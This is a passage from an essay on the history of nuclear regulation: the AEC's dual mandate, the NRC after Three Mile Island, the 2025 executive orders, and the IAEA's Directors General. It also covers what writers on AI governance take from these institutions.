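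In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho ran tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. About 90 percent of the emergency cooling water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The tests showed that the AEC's methods for predicting an accident were unreliable, although the model differed from a real reactor in too many ways to show that real systems would fail. The AEC kept the results from the public and, for a time, even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it issued interim cooling rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem.

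The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, attacked the rules, and some scientists in the AEC's laboratories shared its doubts. The AEC then held 135 days of public hearings over a year and a half, which produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. AEC experts contradicted one another in front of reporters. The final rule differed only slightly from the interim one, though Walker and Wellock consider the changes important. A year of frank testing in 1971 would probably have cost the industry less than the hearings did.

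A dual mandate can lead to rules that are too strict as well as too lax. In 1969 two scientists at an AEC laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, estimated that there would be 17,000 extra cancers a year if the whole population received the maximum permitted dose of radiation. Most specialists disagreed, since only someone standing permanently at a plant's fence could receive that dose. Most plants also released less than 3 percent of what the rules allowed. The AEC nevertheless proposed in 1971 to cut the permitted releases about a hundredfold to reassure the public, but many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits.

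### Calvert Cliffs and the split

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to consider how their decisions would affect the environment. The AEC relied on other agencies' assessments and let its licensing boards consider environmental questions only if somebody raised them. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and on July 23, 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's reading of the law made "a mockery of the Act".

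Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who had chaired the AEC for ten years, resigned that month. His successor, James Schlesinger, came from the White House budget office and persuaded the other commissioners not to appeal. In October he told industry leaders that the AEC would now act as a referee and that they should not expect it to fight their political and commercial battles. The statute had not changed since Seaborg's tenure, so this is fair evidence that a chairman, with some help from a court, could change the agency's behaviour. But Schlesinger could not restore the agency's reputation. In 1972 the AEC had to drop a plan to bury radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine after state geologists were proved right that the site was unsuitable.

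Critics of nuclear power wanted to split the AEC because they did not trust a promoter to regulate. President Nixon wanted a separate licensing agency because he hoped, after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, that it would approve reactors faster. Congress split the AEC through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Weapons and research went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Safety regulation went to the NRC, another five-member commission with staggered terms and protection from dismissal. The act did not settle whether the NRC should be stricter or faster than the AEC, because its supporters disagreed.

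### Three Mile Island

The NRC opened in January 1975 with the AEC's regulatory staff and most of its rules. Two months later a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, looking for air leaks with a lit candle, set fire to electrical cables and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. The fire showed that a single mishap could knock out several backup systems at once.

On March 28, 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. The emergency cooling system started correctly, but the operators misread the situation and cut its flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped. Later studies found no increase in cancer attributable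 to the accident.

The NRC handled the emergency badly. Its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, worried that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, and the news alarmed people nearby. About 144,000 people left the area over five days. The NRC then determined that there was too little oxygen in the vessel for the bubble to burn.

President Carter asked a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. The commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, published that October, concluded that the NRC was so busy licensing plants that it had not given overall safety first priority. One sitting commissioner had said that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". Kemeny's group also saw the AEC's outlook in senior staff below the commissioners. Five years after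 the law separated the two jobs, many of these officials still worked as they had before.

Other defects had little to do with sympathy for the industry. When a safety problem affected many plants, the staff labelled it "generic" and could license each plant while the problem went unsolved, sometimes for years. Applicants had to analyse only accidents in which one system failed, but several failed at Three Mile Island. The two-step procedure from the Fermi case was also still in use. By the time of the full safety review, a company had already spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, which made officials reluctant to order large changes.

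The NRC had also received a warning. In September 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interrupted emergency cooling in a similar way, but the plant suffered no serious damage. An NRC publication described the incident as a valve malfunction and did not mention what the operators had done. An inspector spent five months in 1978 trying to interest his superiors in the problem. He finally bypassed them and went to two of the commissioners, who met him a week before the Three Mile Island accident.

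The commissioners had little control over the agency. They had delegated most licensing cases to an appeal board and had adopted strict rules against discussing pending cases with their own staff. *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980*, testimony from Congress's audit office, the GAO, came to a similar view, calling the NRC's first five years complacent and finding that the commissioners had not set measurable goals or defined their own role.

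### One administrator or a stronger chairman

The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency. The administrator would serve a long term that did not coincide with the president's, though the president could dismiss them at any time. A separate committee of up to 15 people, including state governors and members of the public, would report each year on the performance of the agency and the industry. The commission also wanted the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to have a larger staff and the right to intervene in licensing hearings, and it proposed a presumption in favour of safety improvements unless their costs clearly outweighed their benefits.

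The advice about dismissal is surprising from a group that thought the NRC was too close to industry. The group seems to have reasoned that a leader nobody can remove, in an agency nobody directs, is accountable to no one. An agency with one head would also have been better at managing an emergency, which five people deciding by vote had done poorly. A commission still has advantages for slow decisions such as general rules, where a minority can put its objections on record. The GAO suggested strengthening the chairman if Congress kept the commission.

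Carter took this middle course. He announced his response in *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, remarks of December 7, 1979, and removed Hendrie as chairman but left him on the commission. A White House letter (1979) told Hendrie that the president wanted leadership from outside and that John Ahearne, another commissioner, would take over temporarily. Under the White House's *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the chairman would run daily operations and take charge in an emergency, but would follow policies set by all five commissioners. *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* gave the chairman power to prepare the budget and to hire and dismiss most staff.

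The commissioners told Congress that the plan would worsen the NRC's organisation and cause "friction and distrust", according to *Statement of John F. Ahearne*, though Ahearne disagreed with parts of their position. In May, Carter sent Congress amendments, which he described as a way to make central management more accountable (Carter, 1980). The plan took effect that autumn.

Finding an outsider to serve as chairman was harder. In July 1980 Carter chose Albert Carnesale, a nuclear engineer at Harvard, and promised "strong, concerned leadership" in *Statement on the Designation of Albert Carnesale as Chairman*. The Senate never confirmed him. In March 1981, before any outsider had held the job, President Reagan made Hendrie, who had led the NRC during the accident, chairman again for a few months.

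The friction that the commissioners had predicted came thirty years later, when Chairman Gregory Jaczko used the emergency powers from the 1980 plan after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. By then the chairman had enough power to bypass the other commissioners but still needed their votes to make policy. The other four, two Democrats and two Republicans, complained to the White House that he withheld information and intimidated staff. Jaczko denied it and said that they were resisting stronger safety rules. He resigned in 2012.

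### INPO and Naval Reactors

In response to Three Mile Island, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta in December 1979. INPO sends teams of experienced engineers and operators to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and gives the results to chief executives in private. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium and embarrass its chief executive in front of the others. The companies had good reason to police one another, because an accident at the worst plant would harm all of them.

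INPO can look at management habits that are hard to put into a regulation. Its reports are confidential, so people may speak more freely to its inspectors, but the public cannot judge its work. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the company's board, and the chief executive soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once a regulator had closed the plant. After 1980, American reactors went from producing under 60 percent of their possible output to about 90 percent. INPO, new NRC rules and more experienced owners all contributed, and their effects are hard to separate.

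Naval Reactors, the office that builds and oversees the US Navy's nuclear engines, has never separated promotion from safety. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it from 1949 to 1982, holding posts in both the navy and the AEC, and later in the Department of Energy. He personally interviewed officers for the programme and held designers and contractors to his own standards. A 1982 order, which Congress later made law, gives the director an eight-year term so that he or she outlasts most administrations. The navy reports no reactor accident in the programme's history. This is a serious counterexample to the view that a dual mandate must fail, but Naval Reactors serves one customer, sells no electricity, and can order a ship's reactor shut down without bankrupting a company. Outsiders also see little of its work, and a director with so much power can abuse that power. In 1985 the navy secretary censured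 Rickover for accepting gifts worth more than $60,000 from a submarine builder.

### The orders of 2025

In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their important rules to the White House budget office. In a second order on May 23, which concerned only the NRC, he blamed the commission for the shortage of new reactors. He directed it to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a reactor, and within 12 months on an application to keep an existing one running. The NRC's earlier schedules had allowed about three years for many new designs. The order also called for a cap on applicants' hourly fees and a smaller role for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

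The NRC had nine months to propose a complete revision of its regulations and another nine, until November 2026, to finish it. As part of the revision, it had to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk, and consult the Defense and Energy Departments about new limits. Under a companion order, the Energy Department was to approve test reactors itself, and the NRC had to create a faster route for designs that the Defense or Energy Department had already tested. These changes gave the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, some of the influence over reactor safety that Congress had taken from the AEC in 1974.

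On June 13 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran to 2029. Hanson had been chairman until that January. He said the president had given no cause. A White House spokeswoman said leaders work better when they pursue the same goals. Annie Caputo, a Republican, resigned some weeks later, which left three commissioners. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision on the FTC removed most of the legal basis for contesting such a dismissal.

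The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wants Congress to undo these changes. Its paper *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* argues that the Defense and Energy Departments lack relevant experience with radiation limits and have an incentive to speed up AI, whose data centres need electricity. The paper also describes the NRC before 2025 as free of political and industry influence, which is too generous. The Kemeny Commission found that industry opposition had delayed better control-room instruments before Three Mile Island, and every president has chosen the NRC's chairman.

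Critics worry most about the combination of changes. The 2025 orders gave the president more control and weakened the technical check. The administrator Kemeny proposed would also have served at the president's pleasure, but with a stronger advisory committee, an outside oversight body and a legal presumption in favour of safety. A commissioner who thinks, as Murray did in 1956, that the staff need more data now has to weigh a fixed deadline and the risk of dismissal. Nobody can yet tell whether decisions have become less safe, because severe accidents are rare and a poor licensing decision may take decades to cause one.

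### Did the NRC strangle nuclear power?

Critics of the NRC point to its record on new reactors. Only two of the reactors whose construction it has approved since 1978 have entered commercial operation, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. NuScale, which develops small reactors, has said that it spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for approval, and the technical review took about three and a half years. Applicants pay for the staff's time by the hour, so a slow review increases their fees as well as delaying their projects.

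Jack Devanney, an engineer who writes about the cost of nuclear power, blames the agency's incentives. In *TMI Lessons*, he argues that the Kemeny reforms only rearranged the organisation chart and did nothing to align the NRC's goals with the need for cheap, clean electricity at a tolerable risk. The criticism has some merit. An accident could end a regulator's career, but nobody loses a job because a utility decided not to build a plant. The 1974 act removed the officials who had a duty to worry about plants going unbuilt.

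Walker and Wellock report that utilities ordered no new plants after 1978, so the rules that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island do not easily explain why orders stopped. Growth in electricity demand had slowed, and borrowing was expensive. The NRC stopped granting operating licences after the accident but resumed full-power licences in August 1980, and it issued more than 40 in the next nine years. Many of those plants cost far more than planned, partly because new safety rules forced changes during construction. State governments were sometimes the obstacle. New York refused to take part in emergency planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the owner gave up a finished reactor that had cost more than $5 billion.

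Vogtle's owners applied for a licence for two new reactors in 2008 and received it in February 2012. The reactors were completed in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and the cost rose from $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Unfinished design work, faulty components and the main contractor's bankruptcy caused much of the delay and extra cost, although the need for NRC approval of design changes added to both. The Flamanville reactor in France, under a different regulator, ran twelve years late and cost about four times its original budget. Faster licensing would therefore help small companies waiting for a first approval, but it would do much less to reduce the cost of a large plant.

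Reviews had also become faster before the 2025 orders could have much effect. Congress passed a law in 2024 to speed up licensing and lower fees for new designs. The NRC approved a second NuScale design in May 2025, less than two years after accepting the application. That December it completed the safety review of a reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, rather than the 27 originally planned. So the agency could work faster without its commissioners losing their protection from dismissal, though the May order may have helped in the Wyoming case.

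### What AI writers take from it

Some writers on AI admire the arrangement that Congress later abandoned. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), by Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, presents the 1954 act as a model because it let companies commercialise a technology under a single federal regulator. Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, also wants one comprehensive law like the 1954 act, passed early so that safety isn't added later, as it was with the internet. A single federal framework gave companies clear rules, but it also produced the Fermi permit and the secrecy about the cooling tests. Anyone copying it for AI would have to say which agency could stop a project.

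Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, would give a large role in governing AI to the Department of Energy, which has laboratories, supercomputers and experience with secrets. The department descends from the AEC's promotional half. He expects its AI programme both to advance the technology and to develop ways of governing it, so his proposal would bring back a dual mandate. The practical argument for this, which Anderson's staff made in the 1950s, is that the experts are already there. The NRC's history undercuts that argument, but only partly. When Congress split the AEC in 1974, the regulatory staff kept working, so their expertise wasn't lost, but they took the AEC's habits with them. An "NRC for AI" would face the same difficulty if it recruited mainly from AI companies.

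In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser treat the AEC's secrecy as a warning. They accept that some information about weapons had to stay secret, but argue that the classification system grew until it blocked legitimate research and let officials use it against critics such as Oppenheimer. AI regulators will also handle information that could be dangerous if made public. The cooling tests suggest that regulators should quickly give outside experts any evidence that a safety measure might fail, even when they cannot share the details of an attack or a weapon.

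Just Security (2025) argues that the main lesson of Three Mile Island is commercial. One accident turned the public against nuclear power, so AI companies should want enough oversight to prevent a similar disaster. The article cites an analysis that associates the accident with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. Part of that fall probably had other causes, because American orders for reactors had already stopped, but polls after the accident showed for the first time that more people opposed new plants than supported them. The article recommends expert evaluation of AI models and a central system for reporting incidents. Before 1979, the NRC had plenty of incident reports, including one on Davis-Besse, but no office responsible for finding patterns in them. It created one only after the accident.

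## The International Atomic Energy Agency and its Directors General

The IAEA has sent out nuclear inspectors since the early 1960s, and it is the model for proposals to create an "IAEA for AI". Six Directors General have led it since 1957 under a founding treaty, the Statute, that has changed little. Comparing these leaders therefore gives some idea of how much an executive head can add to a fixed set of powers.

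### The bargain of 1957

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested atomic bombs, and nobody expected them to give an international body ownership of their nuclear plants, as the 1946 plan had required. That December President Eisenhower made a smaller proposal to the UN General Assembly. Governments with nuclear material would give some of it to a new agency, which would make it available for electricity, medicine and farming. The agency's Statute opened for signature in October 1956 and took effect in July 1957.

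Under Article II of the IAEA Statute, the agency must seek to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not serve any military purpose. A country could ask for fuel, equipment or training, and in return it would accept *safeguards*, the agency's accounting, monitoring and inspection of nuclear material. This dual mandate suited both poorer countries, which joined mainly for the help, and the nuclear powers, which mainly wanted the inspections.

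The first version of this bargain gave the inspectors little to do. Countries that exported reactors and fuel preferred to sell them directly, so the agency never became the fuel bank that Eisenhower had described. The Statute alone lets the agency inspect only its own projects and any activities that states ask it to inspect. Most of its inspection rights now come from agreements that states signed under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. The treaty let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep them for the time being. All other parties promised not to acquire any and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.

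These agreements work rather like a financial audit. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with operating records, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras so they can tell what happened between visits. This can show that declared material is missing, but it is a poor way to find material the government never declared.

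### Who runs the agency

All 180 member states meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. The Conference approves the budget, the appointment of the Director General and new members. It can discuss anything within the Statute but can only make recommendations about how the agency treats a particular country.

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. The outgoing Board chooses 13 of them for one-year terms: the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the most advanced country in each region that has none of the ten. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms under regional quotas, and they cannot serve two terms in a row. The leading nuclear countries can therefore stay on the Board permanently while most others rotate. No member has a veto. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, and most other decisions need a simple majority.

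The Board appoints the Director General for four years, by custom with a two-thirds majority, and the General Conference must approve the choice. The Statute does not limit the number of terms. Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish physicist, served for twenty years and Hans Blix for sixteen. The Director General hires and organises the staff but remains "subject to the control of" the Board. Neither the Director General nor the staff may seek or receive instructions from outside the agency, and each member state promises not to try to influence them.

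The Statute has no rule on dismissing a Director General, for cause or otherwise. No Director General has ever been dismissed, but a case at a sister organisation shows that the office may be weakly protected. In 2002 the United States persuaded member states to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, less than a year into his second term. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but Bustani did not get the job back.

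The agency employs about 2,500 people. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, which member states pay in fixed shares. Nuclear verification receives €171.4 million, or 39 percent of the operating part. The agency's management had asked for an increase in line with prices, but member states froze the budget at its 2025 level, which cut €51 million from the two-year plan. The agency also needs to raise €159 million from donors in 2026 for activities that the regular budget does not cover. The EU (2026) supported the 2027 budget but warned that repeated freezes amount to real cuts and that late payments repeatedly leave the agency short of cash.

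These sums pay for a rather small inspectorate. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That averages about 38 people on duty worldwide each day, compared with the 300 that the 1946 consultants expected a single diffusion plant to need.

### Iraq and the limits of an audit

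Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards. Inspectors visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared material in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons programmes and let IAEA teams go anywhere. The teams soon uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, partly with an electromagnetic method that the Manhattan Project had used. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings that inspectors had visited.

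Blix, a lawyer and former Swedish foreign minister, had run the agency for ten years by then. He asked member states for more information, including satellite pictures and other intelligence from governments, for the right to inspect places that a country had not declared, and for the Security Council's backing if a country refused.

Much of this needed no new law, because the standard safeguards agreement had allowed "special inspections" since the early 1970s when the agency could not do its job with the information it had. The agency had never used the provision to visit an undeclared site, but in February 1992 the Board confirmed that it could. Blix had this power throughout the 1980s and did not use it, so his leadership alone cannot explain the change. Iraq had embarrassed the Board as much as the inspectors, which made governments willing to listen, though Blix deserves credit for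 asking quickly and knowing what to ask for.

### From suspicion to the Security Council: North Korea

North Korea soon became a test of the new approach. Blix briefed the Security Council on the case in April 1993, and his briefing (IAEA, 1993) explains unusually clearly how a suspicion becomes a formal finding.

The safeguards agreement took effect on April 10, 1992, more than six years after North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On May 4 the government submitted its first declaration. It listed an unfinished plant, called the Radiochemical Laboratory, for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea said it had used the plant once, in 1990, to extract a small amount of plutonium from damaged fuel rods.

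Inspectors arrived in June and took samples. Laboratory analysis contradicted North Korea's account in three ways. The sampled waste came from plutonium that North Korea had not declared, though the analysis could not establish whether there were grams or kilograms of it. The declared plutonium should have left behind other waste, which nobody had shown the inspectors. And the plant appeared to have separated plutonium several times, not once. Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to two mismatched gloves, which meant that the match for each had to exist somewhere.

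Waste is worth looking for because it is hard to hide. A few kilograms of plutonium are about the size of a fist, but separating each kilogram produces around 200 cubic metres of waste. In September two officials visited a building, near the laboratory, that a foreign government had pointed out to them. Their hosts said it had one storey, and the officials saw only military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed workers covering a second site with earth and planting trees on it. The second site's layout closely resembled that of the waste store at Tuwaitha in Iraq, which the agency knew.

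Blix then gradually raised the pressure. At a meeting that ended on December 1, he asked for an informal visit to both sites, thinking that North Korea would accept this more easily than a special inspection. He received no positive reply. In January 1993 he mentioned the special inspection articles and sent a mission to Pyongyang, and on February 9 he formally requested the inspection. North Korea answered that the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work.

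In a closed session in late February, agency experts showed the Board the pictures and the sample results. In a resolution adopted without a vote, the Board called for access and told Blix to report within a month. On March 12 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Blix replied that the country's safeguards agreement remained in force until the withdrawal took effect. On April 1 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

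The Board found that North Korea had broken its agreement by refusing access, and that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted. The agency did not claim that North Korea had diverted material or had a bomb. Inspectors seldom have proof of a weapons programme, and a rule that required proof would let a government avoid a finding of non-compliance by keeping inspectors out.

The Security Council adopted Resolution 825 on May 11, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to comply and asked Blix to continue consulting the North Koreans, according to a letter from Blix in *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993). The Council imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on June 11, a day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group. North Korea never allowed the special inspection, and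 in 1994 it removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about its past plutonium production.

### The Additional Protocol

Requesting special inspections had exposed North Korea but had not gained the agency access to its sites, and a formal request was such a grave accusation that no Director General was likely to make many. Blix's staff therefore worked on ways to look for undeclared activities routinely. Some, such as wiping surfaces for tiny traces of uranium, fell within the agency's existing rights. Others needed each state's consent, and the Board approved a model text for them, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997, a few months before Blix retired.

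A country that accepts the protocol must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to factories that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors may visit other places on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' notice for a building at a site where they are already working, without first accusing the country of anything. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but any state can refuse to join, and Brazil and Egypt are among those that have long done so. Iran applied it voluntarily between 2003 and 2006 and again from 2016 until early 2021, but its parliament never ratified it.

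Using intelligence from governments also created a new danger. The agency has no spy satellites, so it depends on a few countries that do, and they choose what to hand over. The pictures of North Korea were accurate, but the next important documents a government supplied were forged.

### ElBaradei and Iraq in 2003

Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer who had worked at the agency since 1984, succeeded Blix in December 1997. In late 2002, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, IAEA inspectors returned there after a four-year absence. American officials cited two main signs that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme: its attempts to buy strong aluminium tubes, supposedly for centrifuges, and its supposed efforts to get uranium from Niger.

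The United States gave the agency documents about the Niger deal in February 2003. Staff compared them with genuine correspondence and found obvious mistakes, including the signature of a minister who had left office years earlier. On March 7 ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic, that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began that week. American search teams later found that Iraq had not restarted the programme.

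ElBaradei had not stopped the Iraq war, but he remained Director General. When his second term neared its end in 2005, American officials argued that two terms were enough and looked for another candidate. The Washington Post reported that they had also listened to his telephone calls with Iranian diplomats. No rival came forward, most of the Board supported him, and the United States dropped its opposition. The Board reappointed him in June with no votes against, and in October he and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize.

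The appointment rule mattered here as much as ElBaradei's courage. In 1996 fourteen of the fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted to give Boutros Boutros-Ghali a second term as Secretary-General, but the American veto ended his career at the UN. A government that wants to get rid of an IAEA Director General has to persuade a good part of a 35-member Board, and in 2005 the war had made that harder.

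ElBaradei's handling of Iran is more open to criticism. In 2002 an exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In November 2003 ElBaradei reported that Iran had hidden nuclear work for some eighteen years but that there was as yet no evidence of a link to a weapons programme, which American officials found impossible to believe. The Board waited until September 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance and until February 2006 to report it to the Security Council, partly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Tehran. In 2007 ElBaradei agreed a "work plan" with Iran for settling the remaining questions one at a time, and Western diplomats complained that he was acting as a mediator when his job was to inspect.

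His successor, the Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano, handled much of the same evidence very differently. In November 2011 Amano published a detailed annex on Iran's suspected weapons research, much of it based on material the agency had gathered under ElBaradei. Neither man needed new powers to act as he did. An American cable leaked in 2010 had described Amano as firmly on Washington's side on the major questions, which gave Iran an easy way to dismiss the report. Even so, the annex may well have been accurate, and the agency later concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003.

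### Grossi in Ukraine

Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, took over in December 2019 after Amano's death. The Board appointed him to a second term by acclamation in March 2023. He was the only candidate, as hirado.hu's *Rafael Grossi maradhat a NAÜ főigazgatója* (2023) reported. That term runs until December 2027.

Grossi has expanded the Director General's role most in Ukraine. Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. On September 1, Grossi led a team across the front line to the plant and left some of its members there as monitors. By September 2024 he had travelled to Ukraine ten times, and the agency had kept staff at the country's nuclear plants for two years, according to an IAEA Board statement (2024).

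Under its Statute, the agency may help apply safety standards at a government's request, but it cannot send people into a war zone on its own authority. The team needed an invitation from Ukraine and Russia's permission to pass, and Grossi negotiated both in person with the two governments. A more cautious Director General could have stayed in Vienna and issued statements without breaching any legal duty.

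Grossi's staff give the outside world an independent account of power cuts, damage and working conditions at the Zaporizhzhia plant, but they have not made it safe. In November 2026 Grossi told the Board that several of the plant's workers and contractors had been injured or killed, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (*IAEA chief highlights risks posed by ongoing shelling of Zaporozhye NPP*).

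### Grossi and Iran

On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined later that month. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran accused the agency of helping the attackers. Massoud (2025) reported in *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* that Grossi "vigorously" rejected this and said nobody could believe that an IAEA report would trigger military action. His report may not have caused the attack, but the timing made it easy for Iranian politicians to connect the two.

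Before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. By the agency's standard, that is enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but does not know how much has survived in total, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

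Grossi tried to get inspectors back into Iran one step at a time. In September 2025 he signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections, and by November the agency had inspected many of the facilities that had not been bombed (IAEA, 2025). The bombed sites stayed closed to inspectors. Later that month the Board demanded more information about the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. A second war began on February 28, 2026, with further attacks on nuclear facilities.

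In June 2026 the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium, and on September 9 it voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Statute says the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Council, which appears to make reporting automatic. But governments had waited fifteen months after finding Iran in non-compliance, so reporting had become a second political decision. The Board had found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Council on the same day.

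Russia and China can also block the Council from acting. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the 2026 referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). After the Board's 2006 referral, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The agency followed the same procedure both times, but the great powers were no longer willing to cooperate in 2026 as they had been in 2006.

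In his latest report, dated November 13, Grossi proposes "incremental steps" towards normal inspections. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, in Hürriyet Daily News, says that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant and that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. Iran's president says it will accept verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Grossi's patience brought some inspections in the autumn of 2025, but further access seems to depend on an end to the war, which he cannot bring about.

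### The campaign for Secretary-General

Grossi is also a candidate to succeed António Guterres, whose term as UN Secretary-General ends on December 31, 2026. He has stayed at the IAEA while campaigning. In an informal Security Council poll on October 30, he received nine favourable votes, his best result (La Crítica, *Rafael Grossi tuvo su mejor elección*, 2026). A candidate needs at least nine votes, but any permanent member can veto the choice. In the tenth poll, on November 30, he fell to seven in favour and eight against, with three of the five permanent members opposing him (Wagenheim, *UN secretary-general race still undecided after 10 straw polls*, 2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica and Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates were ahead of him.

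The candidacy creates a conflict of interest that the Statute does not address. The Statute forbids the Director General to take instructions from governments, but not to seek their support for another post. Grossi needs the goodwill of the United States, Britain and France, which sponsored the resolution against Iran, and of Russia and China, which opposed it. Nothing in the public record suggests that he has changed a finding to win votes, and his poor showing among the permanent members does not look like a reward for doing so. But Iran had already called the agency's reporting "politically influenced", and a Director General who was not seeking another post would be easier to defend against that charge. A founding treaty could require the head of an inspectorate to resign before seeking another international post, or bar the head from taking one for a few years after leaving office.

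### Consent, promotion and unequal treatment

The most serious criticism of the IAEA is that it can inspect a country only as long as the country lets it. Inspectors have no power to force their way into a site, and a state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. The agency's supporters answer that few states would have accepted anything stronger, which is probably right. Inspectors could go anywhere only once, in Iraq after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Most countries either never wanted a bomb or have been deterred by the threat of exposure. The system is weakest with the few governments willing to accept the consequences of refusing inspection.

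Combining the promotion and policing of nuclear energy has done less damage at the IAEA than it did at the US Atomic Energy Commission. The agency does not license reactors, so no inspector has to choose between approving a plant and meeting a target for new ones. The failure in Iraq came from rules that covered only declared material, and there is little sign that inspectors kept quiet to protect an aid programme. Promotion does compete with safeguards for money, though. The three programmes for nuclear power, other nuclear techniques and technical cooperation receive €127 million of the 2026 operating budget, and technical cooperation receives another €129 million from outside it. Without this work, developing countries would have much less reason to pay for safeguards. The agency can also withhold aid as a penalty. The Board suspended about twenty aid projects in Iran in 2007, but Iran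 went on enriching uranium.

The complaint about unequal treatment has more substance. The five recognised weapon states accept only the inspections they choose. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the agency inspects only particular facilities there, while Iran joined and has to open all its nuclear material to inspection. The Board uses its discretion even among treaty members. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it almost to weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. South Korea was an American ally, but it had also come forward and cooperated, and the quantities were far smaller than Iran's, which justifies some of the difference in treatment.

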